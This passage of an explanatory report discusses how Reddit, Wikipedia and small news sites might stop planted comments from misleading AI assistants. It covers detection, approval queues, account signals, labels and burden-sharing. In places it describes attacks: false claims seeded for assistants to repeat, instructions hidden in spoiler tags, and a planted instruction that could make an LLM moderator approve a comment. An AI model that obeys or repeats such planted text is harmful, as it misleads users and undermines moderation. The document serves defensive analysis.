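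### What the platforms forbid and what they count

Reddit's sitewide rules prohibit spam and inauthentic content, according to a statement from the company in Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026). A business that promotes itself through fake customers is therefore breaking the rules, but this is difficult to prove.

In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to prove that a human runs them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit will do this only in rare cases, when an account shows signs of automation, and may restrict accounts that fail. The check should make bots more expensive to run, but it does little about people who are paid to post, because they would pass.

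Reddit reports that it detects about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancels nearly two million fake votes, according to Kumari in *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*. MediaPost adds that Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day. These figures count only what Reddit caught, so they can't show what share it missed.

Reddit also says that its users' exposure to spam fell by 20% year on year in the first quarter. That is a sensible measure of how pleasant the site is to read, but it doesn't measure the harm described here, because a planted comment in an old thread might get ten human views in a month and still reach thousands of people through an assistant.

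A new Wikipedia rule bans text generated by a language model from new and existing articles, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. The rule doesn't cover false claims that people type by hand, although Wikipedia's other content policies still apply.

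In guidance quoted in Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, Wikipedia warns that some people naturally write like a language model. It therefore asks for evidence beyond style before any sanction, such as whether the text complies with the core content policies and what else the editor has recently changed.

### A planted claim looks like an opinion

A false restaurant tip can look like something an honest user might have written. Zhang told 404 Media that it is hard to tell planted text from a real user's comment by its content alone, and that a moderator can hardly forbid people to recommend restaurants. The planted text in the Cornell study was also very short, which leaves a moderator little to examine.

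Researchers have measured how hard it is for software to catch planted comments. Injection detectors missed most false safety warnings, and fluency filters rated planted comments as more fluent than genuine ones. The evidence that human moderators struggle comes from personal accounts, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how many planted comments would survive moderation on a real forum.

A classifier trained for the task might do better than the general tools, but Zhang and colleagues see three obstacles. Nobody has a labelled collection of planted and honest comments to train it on. Marketers would change their methods faster than developers could update it. The classifier would also discard honest posts that happen to mention a brand, and the r/biohackers moderator feared that human moderation would do the same.

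Even a skilled moderator can delete more honest comments than planted ones, because honest comments are so much more common. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments a day and five of them are planted. A moderator who caught four of the five and misjudged only 2% of the honest comments would delete about 20 honest comments a day.

### The people harmed don't report it

Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that Reddit relies heavily on its users to remove content that breaks its rules. This works for insults and obvious spam because they bother the people reading the page. Someone misled by an assistant has usually never visited the forum, and if the advice turns out badly, they are likely to blame the assistant or the business it recommended.

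Otterbank Cycles would have the same difficulty. A customer who hears from an assistant that a service costs £90 goes elsewhere without saying why. The news site's editor sees only a mild complaint about a price, and no reader has reported it. This is an inference from how reporting works, as the studies described so far did not count reports.

### Old threads and deleted comments

The new rule at r/biohackers applies to new posts. PPC Land points out that the moderators can't control what AI systems have already taken from older threads. PPC Land doesn't measure how much planted text those threads contain.

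False text can stay online for years. The Reddit joke about glue on pizza was 11 years old when Google's AI Overview used it. One editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that other editors didn't discover for more than a decade, according to Zhang and colleagues. Neither case shows how often this happens. The Cornell study can't show how long a planted comment would keep appearing, because it collected search results at only one point in time.

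Moderation also varies between forums. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Corsi and colleagues, which found that Reddit communities with well-established institutions correct more misinformation themselves, while some others consistently upvote unreliable content. An attacker can post in a community that upvotes unreliable content, provided its threads appear in search results.

Deleting a comment removes it from the live page, but a search engine may keep showing the old text until it crawls the page again. Zhang and colleagues mention this lag for new and edited content, and it should apply to deletions too. It is harder to remove copies elsewhere, such as a review in a shop chatbot's knowledge base or the news articles that repeated the glue advice.

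*Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes one counterexample, in which Reddit removed four communities that the marketing company OtterlyAI had built for an experiment. Reddit's stated reason was content manipulation. The communities held 240 posts, and Tousseyn says all 474 AI citations pointing to them also disappeared.

So deleting posts can change what assistants cite, at least when a whole community is removed. But the evidence is one company's count of its own lost citations, and a claim can survive in an answer that relies on another page. It was also an easy case for Reddit, since OtterlyAI had described its artificial engagement in a published report.

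### Text that only the machine reads

A moderator who checks the displayed page can miss a planted instruction that is hidden from view. Khodayari and colleagues found hidden injections mostly in places where visitors can't write, so the main evidence about comments is Brave's demonstration with a Reddit spoiler tag.

A planted claim has no need to hide, and invisible text would only attract suspicion if someone found it.

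Automated moderation may create another weakness. Reddit now uses language models to look for subtle, coordinated fake behaviour, according to Kumari. If such a model reads the comment it is judging, an instruction planted there might cause it to approve the comment. A model that can only approve or reject has no private data to leak, but the attacker needs only a wrong approval. This risk follows from how language models process text, and Reddit's figures don't show whether anyone has tried it.

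### Approval queues and limits on new accounts

A site can hold every comment until a moderator approves it. The local news site in the Otterbank example could do this, since it has only three comments on an article. Its editor would probably reject a comment that openly gave instructions to an AI system. But the editor would have to phone the shop to catch the false price, and few editors would do that for every comment about a business.

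Approving every comment before it appears takes a lot of time on a busy forum. If a forum receives 500 comments a day and moderators spend 30 seconds on each, approval takes more than four hours of volunteer time a day, without any fact-checking. It also delays replies, which disrupts conversation. Moderators would have to approve edits too, because in the case of the dose-tracking app, the link appeared after the discussion had started.

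Megathreads are a compromise that takes less work. Moderators have one page to watch for each subject, and an agency can no longer open its own thread about peptides. The drawback for members is that discussions are harder to find later. It isn't clear how much megathreads protect assistants, since they also consist of comments from strangers. A general weekly thread may match a specific question less well than a thread devoted to that question, but nobody has reported testing this.

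Sites can also restrict new accounts, for example by holding back their first few comments. This stops the laziest attackers, but warmed-up accounts are designed to pass such limits. The restrictions also delay honest newcomers, because moderators can't easily tell a customer who opens an account to warn others about badly fitted brakes from a rival who opens one to lie about them.

### Judging the account

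Since the text reveals so little, a site can look at how the account behaves. Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, trained classifiers to predict which reviews Yelp had filtered out. Earlier classifiers had reached about 90% accuracy from wording alone, but they were tested on fake reviews that researchers had paid people to write. On reviews posted to Yelp, wording predicted the filtering less accurately, while reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day, predicted it very well.

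The study used labels from Yelp's own filter, so it can't confirm that the reviews Yelp distrusted were false. If the filter relied on behaviour, behaviour would naturally predict its decisions.

Reddit says it examines signals from the moment someone creates an account. This is probably the most promising approach against agencies, which need many coordinated accounts. It is much weaker against a single comment or a few accounts that each post once, because these leave hardly any pattern. Some of the attacks described earlier needed only one altered page or a handful of false reviews.

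The approach also favours large platforms. Reddit can compare an account with millions of others, while a local newspaper may only ever see one comment from a given person.

Stricter identity checks would make extra accounts harder to get. Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, mentioned to 404 Media the idea of biometric verification for commenters, but said he was not advocating it and that such measures become more disruptive the further a site takes them. Health forums would lose members who write only because they can stay anonymous.

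### Keeping comments away from machines

Removing hidden text is the easiest technical measure, though it doesn't affect false claims in visible text. The site's software can delete invisible characters and block formatting that makes text unreadable. Some of this formatting has legitimate uses, such as spoiler tags in film discussions, so a site might keep the tags for readers but omit the hidden text from what it sends to machines.

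A site could go further and withhold all comments from automated visitors. Sites usually do this by asking crawlers, in a file called robots.txt, to stay away from certain pages. Reddit used the file in 2024 to block AI companies without a licence, though its chief legal officer acknowledged to Mashable that it was not legally enforceable. According to PPC Land, the change left Google as the only search engine that could show recent Reddit content.

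Even if a site effectively blocks an AI assistant, the assistant can still get some of its content. A site that wants visitors from a search engine usually lets it show excerpts, which the assistant can read, as the agents in the Cornell study did with Reddit threads. An AI browser also gets past the block.

Withholding comments would mean losing useful ones. Reddit also has a commercial reason not to withhold them, because it licenses its users' conversations to OpenAI and Google.

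The companies behind assistants can reduce their use of a site themselves, and more quickly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from Promptwatch, which tracks AI citations. Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August, then fell 86% to 0.52% by mid-August. It isn't clear from the figures why the share fell, or whether ChatGPT still read Reddit without citing it. They do show how little control moderators have over their forum's influence on an assistant. A change like this affects well-run and neglected forums alike.

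### Labelling comments by author

Labels would let an assistant keep the comments and still identify where they came from. Reddit has introduced some for human readers. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes verified profiles for brands and an "App" label for accounts that use automation, which began to appear on profiles on 31 March 2026.

Both labels depend on the account holder's cooperation. A company can register its brand and get a verified profile, but it can also pay someone to pose as a customer from an unlabeled account, so an account without a label isn't necessarily independent.

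A label that marks text as a visitor's doesn't depend on the visitor's honesty, because the site's software can track which text came through the comment form. Websites can already add a machine-readable label using Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages, which has a comment type with an author field. Like rel="ugc" on links, the label is useful only if the extractor keeps it and the assistant takes it into account.

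It's unclear whether any commercial assistant uses such labels to decide how far to trust a sentence. According to a Mashable headline, Google's AI Mode labels some posts from Reddit and other social media "Expert Advice", which may encourage users to trust them too much.

With a reliable label, an assistant reading the Otterbank page could report that the article gives the price as £45 and that one commenter disagrees. The customer would know to ask the shop, and the news site wouldn't appear to have published an error. The label still wouldn't show which price was right. On a forum, where visitors write everything, the label would add almost nothing unless it also included details such as the age of the account.

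### Who should carry the burden

Zhang thinks the problem belongs more to the AI companies than to the platforms, because embarrassing answers damage the AI companies' interests. Triedman adds that assistants leave the moderators of sites like Reddit and Wikipedia to judge what is trustworthy. Those moderators volunteered to keep a forum useful for its readers, not to check sources for a commercial product, and they can't see which comments the product uses or how it interprets them.

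An AI company knows which pages its assistant retrieved and can require independent support before the assistant repeats a serious claim. Changing the assistant also protects its users on every website, including forums that nobody moderates any more. AI companies may also face legal pressure, since 404 Media reports that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews show. It is unclear how courts in other countries would treat a false claim that an assistant took from a comment.

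Platforms should arguably bear the burden because they have evidence that AI companies lack. Reddit can see when someone opened an account and whether ten accounts vote together, while an assistant often receives only the text of the comment. Reddit can also delete a comment at the source, so that each AI company doesn't have to detect it separately. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its licence, according to PPC Land, and a company that sells conversations as a source for AI can reasonably be expected to keep them free of manipulation.

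Reddit accepts part of this responsibility and told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years. But the company receives the licence money, while unpaid moderators do much of the work. Its profit is therefore a reason to ask Reddit for better detection and tools, not to ask more of the volunteers at r/biohackers. The argument from profit is weaker still for a local news site, which probably has no licence income and knows almost nothing about its commenters.

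Companies that plant the text can face penalties. Google updated its spam policies in May 2026 to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode explicitly, according to PPC Land, and OtterlyAI lost its four communities. Penalties can deter a business that has a reputation to protect, but they are risky when the only evidence is a comment praising the business, because a rival could have posted it to get the business punished.

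Platforms and AI companies could sensibly divide the work according to what each can see. Platforms would look for coordinated accounts, and AI companies would keep track of who wrote each passage and give a lone comment little weight in serious matters. Reddit already supplies Google with structured data under a licence, and it could use the same connection to report that a moderator has deleted a comment or that its author joined yesterday. Small sites have no such connection, so an assistant reading their pages would have to rely on the labels on the page.
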